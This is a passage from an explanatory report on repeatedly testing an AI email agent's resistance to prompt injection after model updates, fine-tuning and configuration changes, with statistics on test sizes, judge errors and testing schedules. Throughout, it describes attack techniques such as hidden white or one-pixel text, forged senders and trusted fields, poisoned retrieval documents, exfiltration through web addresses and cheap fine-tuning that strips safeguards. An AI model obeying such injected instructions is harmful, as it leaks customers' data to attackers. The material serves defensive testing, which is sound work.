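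Anthropic's own tests offer some support for that direction. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also readier than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. But the card also reports that it was Anthropic's most robust model so far on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Franco's study measured jailbreaks, so the company with the email agent can learn little from its ranking about which model would protect Northgate's contract.

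### Prompt injection across successive releases

For prompt injection, most of the evidence on successive releases comes from developers' system cards. These results are comparable only when the developer ran the same test on each model. The Opus 5 card includes results from the same test for Opus 5 and three older models. The figures below are attack success rates with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched on and no added safeguards.

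| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Coding, per attempt | 7.03% | 0.45% | 0.31% | 0.56% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, per attempt | 7.14% | 0.82% | 2.25% | 0.54% |
| Using a web browser, per attempt | 31.5% | 29.7% | 0.93% | 3.70% |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the rate fell in every test. Results for the other models were less consistent. Anthropic reported at release that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external Gray Swan test of prompt injection, but in the browser it was nearly as vulnerable as Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 did better than the later Opus 5 in coding and in the browser but worse in the other two tests.

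Deployers also need to check which safeguards were running when the browser figures were measured. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlights an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. That result is for Opus 5 inside Anthropic's own product, with probes on incoming text and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. A company that builds its own agent on the model can't assume the same protection.

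Anthropic ran the Gray Swan benchmark on the public service of its competitor, OpenAI. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates were higher for the other two GPT-5.6 models, at 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A deployer that moved from GPT-5.5 to Luna would have more than doubled attackers' success rate on this benchmark.

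The developers haven't published enough results for a wider comparison. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 contained a single score from an internal test with known attacks, and Google had published no prompt-injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

#### Misleading comparisons

Success rates from different tests don't show whether newer models resist attacks better, because the attacks and scenarios differ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a 4.7% success rate for a single attack on Opus 4.5 in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The rate for Opus 4.8 on the newer benchmark is 0.5%, which would look like a ninefold improvement. But in Anthropic's browser tests, the rate was 8.0% for Opus 4.5 in an earlier test and 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in the newer one, which would look like a fourfold deterioration. Anthropic has retired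 the earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models were already close to a perfect score.

In the earlier browser test, Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, both had a rate of 13.8%, so the new version brought no gain. Improved safeguards cut the rate to about 2% for both.

#### Improvement with setbacks

Even results from the same test may make newer models look more resistant to attack than they are. The Gray Swan benchmark replays 1,130 attacks from a competition that targeted earlier models. In the coding test, the attacker practised on a previous set of models before Anthropic used it against the latest ones. As the previous section described, attacks developed on weaker models often fail on stronger ones, so attacks developed against the newer models might succeed more often. The computer-use result is stronger evidence because Anthropic's attacker practised directly on the test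 cases. It still succeeded in only 1 of 14 scenarios against Opus 5, compared with 7 against Opus 4.8.

Research on other model families has found similar results. A study by Liu and colleagues, cited in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), found that updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen did not consistently improve resistance to attack. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues themselves studied a related question, the security of the code that models write, in 32 models from seven families. In each family the newest generation wrote more secure code than the first, but the newest proprietary models again made some memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided.

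The evidence best suggests that models are getting better at resisting prompt injection, with setbacks, although it comes largely from one developer's tests over a few months. The three models in Franco's study are too few to establish a trend in either direction for jailbreaks. For both kinds of attack, even if models improve on average, the next version of a deployer's model may not be safer at the particular job it is used for.

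### Silent updates

A deployer can plan a test around an announced release, but Chen, Zaharia and Zou showed in 2023 that a model could also change while keeping the same name. They compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven types of task and found both improvements and declines, as Santos de Moura and colleagues recount.

Some changes are accidents. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, while the model names stayed the same:

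- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change to the distribution of traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, a faulty setting sometimes made unsuitable tokens very likely, so that Thai characters could appear in an English answer.
- New code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden fault that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Engineers had just removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed its cause, and the workaround had been masking this fault.

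Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company investigated because users complained. The routing error affected users unevenly: once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too, while other users noticed nothing. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% through Google's, so a short test through one service could easily have missed it.

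Other changes are deliberate. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays, then reversed the change about five weeks later. A separate fault discarded the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. These changes affected Anthropic's own products but not the service other companies use to rent its models, so a company could have been exposed through its programmers' tools but not through its email agent.

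Both accounts concern quality, and neither reports an effect on security. One is plausible, because the amount of reasoning affects how well a model resists injections. In the card for Opus 5, attacks on Opus 4.8 in the coding test succeeded 7.03% of the time with reasoning and 17.44% without it. In the browser test the effect was reversed, and attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time with reasoning and 17.8% without it. Switching reasoning off is a bigger change than lowering the default effort, but a deployer still can't assume that changing the effort setting is harmless, or predict whether it will make attacks more or less likely to succeed.

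Customers can check for unannounced changes themselves. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit by Gao and colleagues of nine companies that hosted Meta's open Llama models in 2024. At 11 of 31 access points, the answers differed statistically from those of the model Meta had released. The method compares two sets of answers to the same prompts and needs about ten answers per prompt. It detected a range of alterations with a median probability of 77%.

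A customer using a closed model such as Claude has no original to compare against, but it can store the model's answers today and repeat the same prompts next month. If the answers differ, something has changed, but the customer would still have to rerun its attacks to find out whether the change affects security.

### Fine-tuning by the deployer

Fine-tuning can undo protections the provider built into a model. Zhou and colleagues report that Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Even harmless training data weakened the model's safety. The experiment is old and tested refusals, so it does not measure how fine-tuning affects prompt injection in current models.

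The company with the email agent could cause similar damage by accident. Suppose it fine-tunes the model on 5,000 past replies so that the agent adopts the house style. In nearly all of them, an employee did what the customer's email asked, and none shows an employee ignoring a malicious request. The model may therefore learn to do whatever an email asks, along with the style. The provider's published results describe the model before this training, so the company would have to test the fine-tuned version itself. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend safety regression tests as a defence against fine-tuning that degrades a model.

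### Changes to prompts, tools, permissions and documents

A deployer can weaken its system without changing the model. For example, it might add the password for a delivery-tracking site to the agent's standing instructions. An attack that makes the agent repeat its instructions, which was previously nearly harmless, would then reveal the password. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to treat prompts as text that outsiders may recover and to keep secrets out of them.

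New tools can create routes around existing defences. If the company checks every outgoing email and then gives the agent a web browser, an injection can make the agent send data out inside a web address, bypassing the check. A change of permissions can also undo a defence. The company might restrict the agent to the sender's own file and later give it wider access to answer questions about shared deliveries. The old attack on Northgate's contract would then work again.

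Searchable documents are harder to control because they change every day. If the company lets the agent search old correspondence, an attacker's email that did nothing in March may turn up in a search in June, and a filter that checks only new mail won't catch it. An attacker may need to add very little text. PoisonedRAG describes an attack that adds five malicious texts per targeted question to a collection of millions and succeeds about 90% of the time. The collection can change this way without a software release to prompt a new test.

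### Separating a weaker system from a stronger attacker

People may say that a defence has decayed when the attack success rate rises between two tests, whether the system has become weaker or the attacker has become stronger. Reversing an update can undo the first change but not the second. A tester can separate the two by running the old attacks on the new system and the new attacks on the old one.

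Suppose the company tests its email agent in January and finds that 2% of attacks succeed. In June, after a change of model, newer attacks succeed 9% of the time. The company then runs the two missing combinations: the January attacks on the new model, and the newer attacks on the old model.

| | January attacks | June attacks |
|---|---|---|
| January system | 2% | 8% |
| June system | 3% | 9% |

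The newer attacks add six percentage points on either system, and the change of model adds only one. At 500 attempts per test, that one point is the difference between 10 and 15 successes, which could easily be chance, so going back to the old model would achieve little. If the 3% and the 8% were swapped, the update would be the main cause, and the company would have good reason to reverse it.

Jain and colleagues found that an attack that beat one model usually fails on another. If the January emails succeed more often against the June system, that is good evidence of a new weakness, but a lower success rate may only mean that the emails don't suit the new model. A fairer test has the same attacking model write new emails for the June system, with the same instructions and number of attempts as in January.

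Published studies rarely test all four combinations of old and new models with old and new attackers. Franco tested a new model with a new attacker but did not run that attacker on the old model. Anthropic's coding test mainly measures how well new models resist an attacker developed against old ones. Kurakin and colleagues isolated the attacker's contribution by using weaker and stronger attacking models against the same version of Gemini.

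To make the comparison later, the company has to keep the January attacks and attacker, along with the agent's prompts, filters, permissions and a copy of its documents. In June it should repeat the January attacks on the January system instead of copying the 2% from the old report. A clearly different result would suggest an unannounced update. If the provider has withdrawn the January model, the company can still run both sets of attacks on the new model, but it can't tell how much of the 9% the old model would have prevented.

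## Building a test set to rerun after every change

The company needs a stored set of tests, called a regression suite, to compare its email agent in January and in June. The suite contains attacks, harmless tasks and written rules for deciding whether the agent did anything wrong. To build it, the company starts with what an attacker can reach.

### Inputs, actions and forbidden outcomes

The company lists everything the agent can read and who can write to it. Anything an outsider can write to is an entry point for an injection.

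| Entry point | Who can write there | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Email body | Anyone | White text claims that policy requires Northgate's contract |
| Sender's name and subject line | Anyone | The name imitates a manager at Northgate |
| Attachment | Anyone | An invoice has instructions in its hidden properties |
| Old correspondence | Anyone who has ever written | An email from March turns up in a search in June |
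| Customer files | Staff, and customers through web forms | A delivery note contains an instruction |

The company also lists what the agent can do: search files and correspondence, and send replies with or without attachments. From these two lists it writes down the outcomes that must never happen, each specific enough for a program to check. Two examples are "no part of one customer's file reaches anyone else" and "the agent never writes to anyone outside the conversation". "The agent protects customer data" is too vague to check.

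A test set can easily cover theft and miss other kinds of harm. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes three attack goals that its staff added to AgentDojo because the original tasks didn't cover them: making the agent run a program from an untrusted address, send all the user's cloud files to a stranger, or send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. The staff often succeeded with all three. The customer-service agent can't run programs, but it could probably be misused for the other two.

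### Cases for each entry point

In AgentDojo, a test case combines a legitimate task with an attacker's goal. For the email agent, the legitimate task might be to answer a question about a late delivery, and the attacker's goal might be to obtain Northgate's contract. The company writes at least one case for every possible pairing of entry point and forbidden outcome, and runs the cases on a copy of the system with invented customers. The number of runs grows quickly. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that pairs 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios, needed 41,824 attack runs to cover 19 models.

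Each attack must leave the legitimate task possible. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found AgentDojo cases in which the injected text overwrote the bill the agent was supposed to pay, so no agent could have completed the task. After they fixed these cases and some overly strict scoring rules, GPT-4o's completion rate under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19% with no change to the model.

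Some cases should contain false facts instead of hidden orders, because a defence that looks for suspicious orders may find none in them. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes attacks that use fake punctuation to make a model mistake part of a text for a separate, trusted field. Researchers forged the author line of a comment on the programming site GitHub so that it seemed to come from a project's maintainer. Coding agents asked to apply the maintainer's fix would then run the attacker's command if the developer approved it. Similarly, an email could contain a passage that looks like the end of one message and the start of another, in which Northgate asks for its own contract.

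### Stored attacks

The best attacks to store are those that have already worked on the company's own system, in incidents or earlier tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact, frozen suite of core tasks and past failures. Testers compare each run with earlier ones to see whether the system has broken a rule, and ignore changes in wording.

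Public collections of attacks can fill gaps in the test set. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) lists several, including BIPIA, which has injections for testing systems that answer questions about emails, and Tensor Trust, which has more than 563,000 attacks that people wrote in an online game. Most of these need adapting. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all five benchmarks it examined used template attacks that ignored the agent's task.

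Real web pages are another source of test cases. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the security firm Forcepoint found an injection with complete instructions for a PayPal payment. Attackers hide such text by shrinking it to one pixel, making it almost transparent, or placing it in a page's comments and metadata. The company's test set should include each of these tricks, because the software that converts an email to plain text determines whether hidden words reach the model.

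### An adaptive attacker with a fixed budget

Stored attacks don't test how the agent handles an attacker who learns from failure, so the suite also needs an adaptive attacker. To make results comparable, the company keeps the attacking model, its instructions, the feedback it receives and the number of tries the same in every run. Anthropic, for example, allows 200 attempts per scenario in its coding tests and 10 in its browser tests.

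Bhagwatkar and colleagues save money by using stronger attacks only on cases where weaker ones have failed. They start with a stored attack, then try seven templates that disguise the injection as ordinary, trustworthy data. If those fail too, a language model that knows about the defence revises the attack over 10 rounds. The researchers tested their own defence, the Sanitizer, this way. It uses a second model to rewrite whatever a tool returns, leaving out suspected injections. The stored attack never succeeded against it, but the success rate reached 30.0% after all three stages. For PromptArmor, a competing defence, the rate rose from 8.0% to 75.5%, almost entirely because of the templates.

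The company adds new attacks that succeed to the test set for future runs. It should report results for adaptive attacks separately from results for stored attacks, since a rise in one would call for a different response than a rise in the other.

### Harmless tasks

Because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, Bhagwatkar and colleagues also measure the share of tasks the agent completes, both with and without an attack. On τ-bench, a test of conversational agents, a detector cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 56.09% to zero, but it also cut the share of tasks completed without an attack from 51.73% to 6.90%. Similarly, Help Net Security reports that an agent behind PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags, completed only 16.19% of the users' real tasks under one attack.

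The harmless set should include ordinary emails and some that only look suspicious, because a filter that blocks such emails will cause trouble every week. For example, Northgate might ask for its own contract, a customer might forward a phishing email to ask whether it is genuine, and another might write "please ignore my previous message".

### Records

For each result, the company should record the model's name and version, its reasoning setting, the standing instructions, tools, permissions and filters, and the date and time. It should also keep the version of the document collection, details of the attacking model, and the agent's full output and tool calls. With the full output, the company can rescore an old run if it later improves its scoring rule.

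### Production contracts and release gates

A suite protects the company only if a bad result can stop a change. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a system for this, published in April 2026. It has three parts:

- A production contract is a written set of requirements for the model's behaviour, with a measurable threshold for each.
- A risk-category suite groups the tests by the kind of harm they guard against and gives each group its own score.
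- A compatibility gate compares each score with its threshold. If any group falls short, the change waits until someone has reviewed it.

Their example is an assistant that writes code. More than 95% of its database code must pass the tests, all its structured data must be in the correct format, and the security tests must find no violations. Such a gate is a release gate, meaning a rule that blocks a change until stated test results are met. One for the email agent might look like this:

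| Risk category | Test | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data reaches the wrong person | 300 runs of stored attacks | No success |
| New attacks | Adaptive attacker, 20 scenarios, 50 tries each | No success in a scenario that the current version withstands |
| Ordinary service | 200 harmless emails | At least 95% handled correctly |
| Suspicious-looking but genuine requests | 50 emails | At least 90% handled correctly |

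Chishti and colleagues tried their method on seven Claude models, using 25 prompts with 3 to 5 runs each. The prompts covered login functions, data validation and structured output. They collected the answers by hand through the public web interface. Login and database functions stayed stable from model to model, while structured output often changed, a difference that a single overall score could have hidden. For instance, Sonnet 4 wrote one answer in JavaScript instead of Python.

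The trial is too small to prove much more. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers take this as a sign of a silent update, but randomness could explain it equally well, since they saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition rather than statistical calibration. They also ran no prompt-injection attacks, so the trial shows that a deployer can operate such a system but not that it makes an agent safer.

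*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate in use for four weeks. Of 38 evaluation runs, 36 ended in approval and 2 in a recommendation to roll back to an earlier version. The gate stopped one version that cited its sources inadequately. No approved version later triggered a rollback, but the same gate determined what counted as a failure, so this is weak evidence that it approved no faulty versions.

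### The number of runs

Suppose the email agent withstands all 300 runs of the stored attacks. If each run had the same independent chance p of a successful attack, the chance of no successes would be (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this upper bound.

| Runs without a successful attack | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
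|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that passes five runs of one prompt, the most that Chishti and colleagues made, could therefore still fail on that prompt almost half the time. No number of runs can prove that the failure rate is exactly zero, so a contract should require "no success in 300 runs" instead of "0% violations".

The gate will also make mistakes in both directions. A version with a true attack success rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a successful attack. A much better version, with a true rate of 0.1%, has a 26% chance of being stopped. The company can calculate these odds in advance and choose a threshold with error rates it can accept. A few unnecessary reviews are probably justified when customer data is at risk.

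Comparing two versions takes more runs. Suppose the company wants to notice if an update raises the attack success rate from 1% to 3%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally secure (two-sided) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The standard formula gives the runs needed for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

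With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.03, the result is about 765 runs per version. The company would then expect about 8 successful attacks on the old version and 23 on the new one. With only 100 runs per version, it would expect 1 and 3, a difference that chance often produces.

### Repeated attempts and independence

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, but only if the tries are independent. The Decoder's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's earlier benchmark show that the real success rate over repeated tries can be much lower than this kind of calculation predicts.

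| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The prediction fails because attacks succeed within a few tries in some scenarios and fail all 100 times in others. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5 operating a computer, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same one of 14 scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%.

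This also affects the upper bound. If the 300 runs are 60 emails sent five times each, and each email nearly always gets the same result, the company has closer to 60 independent observations, which raises the bound from 1% to nearly 5%. If the 60 emails are all versions of one trick, the company learns very little about other tricks. It would learn more by adding different emails than by repeating the ones it has.

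In any case, the 1% bound applies only to attacks like those in the suite, and not to an attacker who revises each email.

### Judging whether an attack succeeded

The most reliable check is to look at what the agent did. According to *AutoPI* (2026), most agent benchmarks use a program that reads the agent's tool calls or the state of the simulated system afterwards, and some add a language model to judge what a program can't. The email company could put an invented phrase in Northgate's test file and search all outgoing mail for it. The company shouldn't require an explicit refusal as evidence that the agent resisted, because such refusals were rare in the *INFUSE* tests. An agent that resists an injection often carries on with its work.

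Automated checks can be wrong too. If the agent summarises Northgate's prices in its own words, a search for the planted phrase finds nothing, even if the attack worked. A badly designed check can also exaggerate the danger. The benchmark Agent Security Bench forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25%.

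A model used as a judge can recognise a paraphrased contract, but its errors distort the result. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, gives the relationship:

measured rate = (1 − β) × true rate + α × (1 − true rate)

Here α is the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly calls successful attacks, and β is the share of successful attacks that it misses. The researchers compared their judge with people on 279 samples. It wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless answers and missed 18 of 122 harmful ones, so α is 9.6% and β is 14.8%. Applied to three different true rates, these errors give the following results:

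| True attack success rate | Rate the judge would report |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10.3% |
| 3% | 11.8% |
| 70% | 63% |

This judge works tolerably well when most attacks succeed, as in the study it was built for. On the email agent, nearly everything it flagged would be a false alarm, and a version where 1% of attacks succeed would score almost the same as one where 3% do. In principle the company could reverse the formula to recover the true rate, but at such low rates a small error in the estimate of α would matter more than the rate itself. It is simpler for an employee to read everything the judge flags, about 31 of 300 runs, and a sample of the rest to look for missed attacks.

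A judge's accuracy can also fall sharply on unfamiliar material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from jailbreak attempts and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. This result overstates the problem for everyday use, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many easy refusals. It is still a serious warning, because the flagged answers determine the attack success rate.

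The more tries an attacker gets, the more likely it is that a false alarm will be counted as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers, an attacker with 200 independent tries will appear to succeed in 63% of scenarios without a single real success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that samples many answers had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction for false alarms. Using several judges didn't solve this, since they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict.

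Changing the judge, the model that decides whether each attack succeeded, can make a system look more or less secure even when the system hasn't changed. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports that the measured attack success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack, though its experiments used only small models. A judge may also refuse to process harmful text, which is why *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) used an uncensored model. The company should keep the judge's version and instructions fixed, and rescore old outputs whenever it changes either.

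### How a suite goes wrong

Engineers can improve a suite's results without improving security. If they see every stored email and adjust the filter until it blocks each one, the next run shows only that the filter stops those emails. The company should therefore withhold some test cases from the people who build the defences. CAISI applied the same principle to attacks when its staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed injections on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others. Against an older Claude model, the success rate rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81% with the new injections. Because the test tasks were new, the increase couldn't come from fitting the attacks to the tasks used to develop them.

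A large test suite may cover very few attack techniques. Help Net Security reports that automated attack tools tend to reuse a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. One tool passed its own test for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Suppose 90 of the company's 100 emails cite a false policy and 10 forge a sender. A filter that stops only the policy trick would cut the overall success rate to 10% or less, even if every forged sender still worked. Scoring each technique separately would show how often forged senders still worked.

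Testing the model without its tools leaves out most of what can go wrong. In a chat window, the model can't open Northgate's file, so the test shows only what it says about such requests. The suite has to send real messages through the same mail software, filters, search and permissions that customers' emails pass through. The setting can greatly affect the results. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards.

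An average of those two settings would not describe either one. Averages also ignore how much damage each attack does. CAISI tested attacks with five goals and found a mean success rate of 57%, or 80% when each attack had 25 attempts. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files, then demanding a ransom. Data theft succeeded less often than average but would matter far more than the email. The company should set a separate gate for each forbidden outcome, and good results on one should not offset bad results on another.

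### Retiring and replacing cases

A case that every version has withstood for a year no longer helps tell versions apart. The company can remove it from the main score but should keep it in an archive and run it occasionally, because a later change to permissions or tools could make the old attack work again. The company should immediately repair or remove any case with a broken success check. Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise researchers to stop using two well-known benchmarks, Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent can still do its job.

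Replacement test cases should come from recent incidents, successful adaptive attacks, newly published techniques and any tools or data sources the agent has gained. When the system passes every case for one entry point, the most likely explanation may be that the attacks are old, so the company should write harder ones before concluding that the entry point is secure.

After test cases are replaced, new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones, just as when the attacker changes. When the company revises the suite, it should run the old and new suites on the same version of the agent, give the new suite its own version number and start a new trend line.

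## Deciding how often to reassess, and after which changes

A company can reassess its AI system on fixed dates or after relevant events. Fixed dates are easy to plan and budget for, but if the company tests its email agent in January and April and gives it a web browser in February, customers' files may be exposed for two months. Testing after each event avoids this, provided someone notices the event. The company gets no warning of a silent update or of a malicious email sitting unread in old correspondence. It therefore needs to test after the changes it knows about and also on a schedule, to catch any it missed.

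Scheduled reassessment matters more to a company that bought a finished product, because the supplier can change the prompts, filters and tools without notice.

### Events that should trigger a test

| Event | What may have gone wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or reasoning setting | Defences relied on the old model's habits | Full regression suite, including the adaptive attacker |
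| Fine-tuning | The model has lost some of its trained resistance | Full suite, on the model before and after |
| Edit to the standing instructions or a filter | Side effects on other tasks | Stored attacks and harmless tasks |
| New tool | Data has a new way out | New cases for the tool, then the full suite |
| Wider permissions | Old attacks do more damage | Full suite, plus archived attacks that the old permissions blocked |
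| New data source | Outsiders have a new entry point | New cases for that source, then the stored attacks |
| Published class of attack | The suite has no such case | A few new cases within days, and the adaptive attacker if any succeed |
| Incident or near miss | Someone has found a real weakness | A reproduction of the attack, then variants at every entry point |

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend a stable set of tests for fine-tuning, covering safety, privacy, jailbreaks and usefulness. They add that nobody can yet reliably certify that a model keeps its trained safety after fine-tuning or quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. A company that switches to a quantised copy should therefore treat it as a new model.

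The company can test its own changes before the new version handles any customer's email, so a weakness found then has not exposed anyone. After a published attack or an incident, the version customers already use may be vulnerable, so testing should start quickly and on a small scale.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a similar list. AI providers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to update their risk assessment when a model gains tools or computing power, when its use changes materially, or after a serious incident or near miss. The incident may involve a similar model from another company. By the same logic, the discovery of EchoLeak in Microsoft's product was a good reason to test any other assistant that read both outside email and internal files.

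Under the code, advances in testing methods are also a reason to reassess if they cast doubt on earlier results. Kurakin and colleagues' swarm of attacking agents would probably qualify.

#### Many small changes

Minor edits can add up to a serious weakness that testing each edit separately would miss. Suppose ten edits to the agent's instructions each raise the attack success rate by 0.2 percentage points, from 1% to 3% in total. By the previous section's formula, the company would need about 43,000 runs per version to detect the first edit's effect, but only about 765 per version to detect the combined effect of all ten. It should compare each new version with the last one it tested in depth, as well as with the one just before it.

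### How long a weakness stays undiscovered

Suppose a company tests every T days and a weakness appears at a random moment between two tests. The company waits T/2 days on average for the next test, which finds the weakness with probability d. Each miss adds another T days. If the tests are independent, the average number of misses is 1/d − 1, so the mean delay is:

T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

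The table gives this delay in days for several schedules.

| Chance that one test finds the weakness | Weekly | Every 30 days | Every 90 days | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31.5 | 135 | 405 | 1,643 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 45 | 135 | 548 |
| 90% | 4.3 | 18 | 55 | 223 |

If each test has a 50% chance of detecting a weakness, quarterly testing takes 135 days on average to find it, and weekly testing takes 10.5 days. Even a yearly test that never missed anything would take about six months on average. Weekly tests with only a 5% chance of detection would take 136.5 days, about as long as quarterly tests with a 50% chance, if the weekly runs really were independent.

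The company can also decide what average delay it will accept and work out how often to test from that. To find weaknesses an average of 30 days after they appear, it would have to test every 20 days if each test has a 50% chance of finding a given weakness, or about once a week if the chance is 20%.

Some weaknesses remain undiscovered for much longer than the average. With quarterly tests and a 50% chance of detection in each test, a quarter of weaknesses are missed twice in a row and remain undiscovered for more than 180 days. If the company always releases new versions just after a quarterly test, the mean delay rises from 135 to 180 days, because each new weakness goes untested for the first 90 days.

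#### Estimating the chance of detection

The company can estimate d by planting weaknesses in a copy of the system. For example, an engineer could restore an old permission, remove a filter or add a password to the standing instructions without telling the testers. If they find 10 of 20 planted weaknesses, the best estimate of d is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. For quarterly tests, that range corresponds to a mean delay of 79 to 286 days. The testers will probably do worse on real weaknesses, because the planted ones are limited to those the engineer could think of.

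#### When repeating a test doesn't help

The formula assumes that a weakness missed this week has the same chance of being found next week, which isn't true with a stored test set. If the set contains no email with a forged sender, it won't reveal a weakness to forged senders, however often it runs.

Suppose the company's stored attacks always reveal half of all possible weaknesses and never reveal the other half. With weekly runs, the company finds the first half after 3.5 days on average and never finds the rest. The formula would instead give a mean delay of 10.5 days, because a random weakness has a 50% chance of discovery in the first run. The company needs an adaptive attacker to find the other half, and the next table assumes that each adaptive test has an independent 50% chance of finding one of them.

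| Schedule | Mean delay, weaknesses the stored attacks reveal | Mean delay, other weaknesses | Mean delay overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly stored attacks only | 3.5 days | Never found | None |
| Weekly stored, quarterly adaptive | 3.5 days | 135 days | 69 days |
| Daily stored, quarterly adaptive | 0.5 days | 135 days | 68 days |
| Weekly stored, monthly adaptive | 3.5 days | 45 days | 24 days |

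In this invented example, running the stored attacks daily instead of weekly cuts the overall delay by less than two days, while running the adaptive test monthly instead of quarterly cuts it by 45 days. The pattern holds whenever the stored attacks miss a large share of weaknesses. A company that already runs the stored attacks weekly should spend any extra money on adaptive tests.

### Frequent cheap tests and rare deep ones

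A weekly run of stored attacks shows whether a known attack has started to work. It can reveal an unannounced update or a mistaken permission change, and it takes little work because nobody has to devise new attacks. An adaptive test can find new attacks, but only within the scenarios the company has written down. In a deep assessment, people question that list of scenarios. They might discover that the agent's error messages go to an outside supplier, or that customers can edit a field everyone had assumed only staff could edit.

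Even known attacks need to be run more than once. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. If an attack works half the time, a single weekly run will miss it half the time, but five runs will all miss it only about 3% of the time. A single failure after months of success doesn't show that the weakness is gone.

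Deep assessments are too slow to repeat after every change. The European Commission's code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of a model's serious risks, including time to design and debug the tests and analyse the results. A company that changes its agent every week would have replaced the tested version about four times by the end of such an evaluation. It should give the assessors a frozen copy, then add the attacks they find to its regression suite and run the suite on the current version.

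### What EU law requires of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act sets no general interval for security tests. An organisation's duties under the Act depend on whether it provides or deploys the system and on the kind of system or model. The Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. An agent that answers questions about late deliveries is probably not high-risk.

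#### High-risk systems

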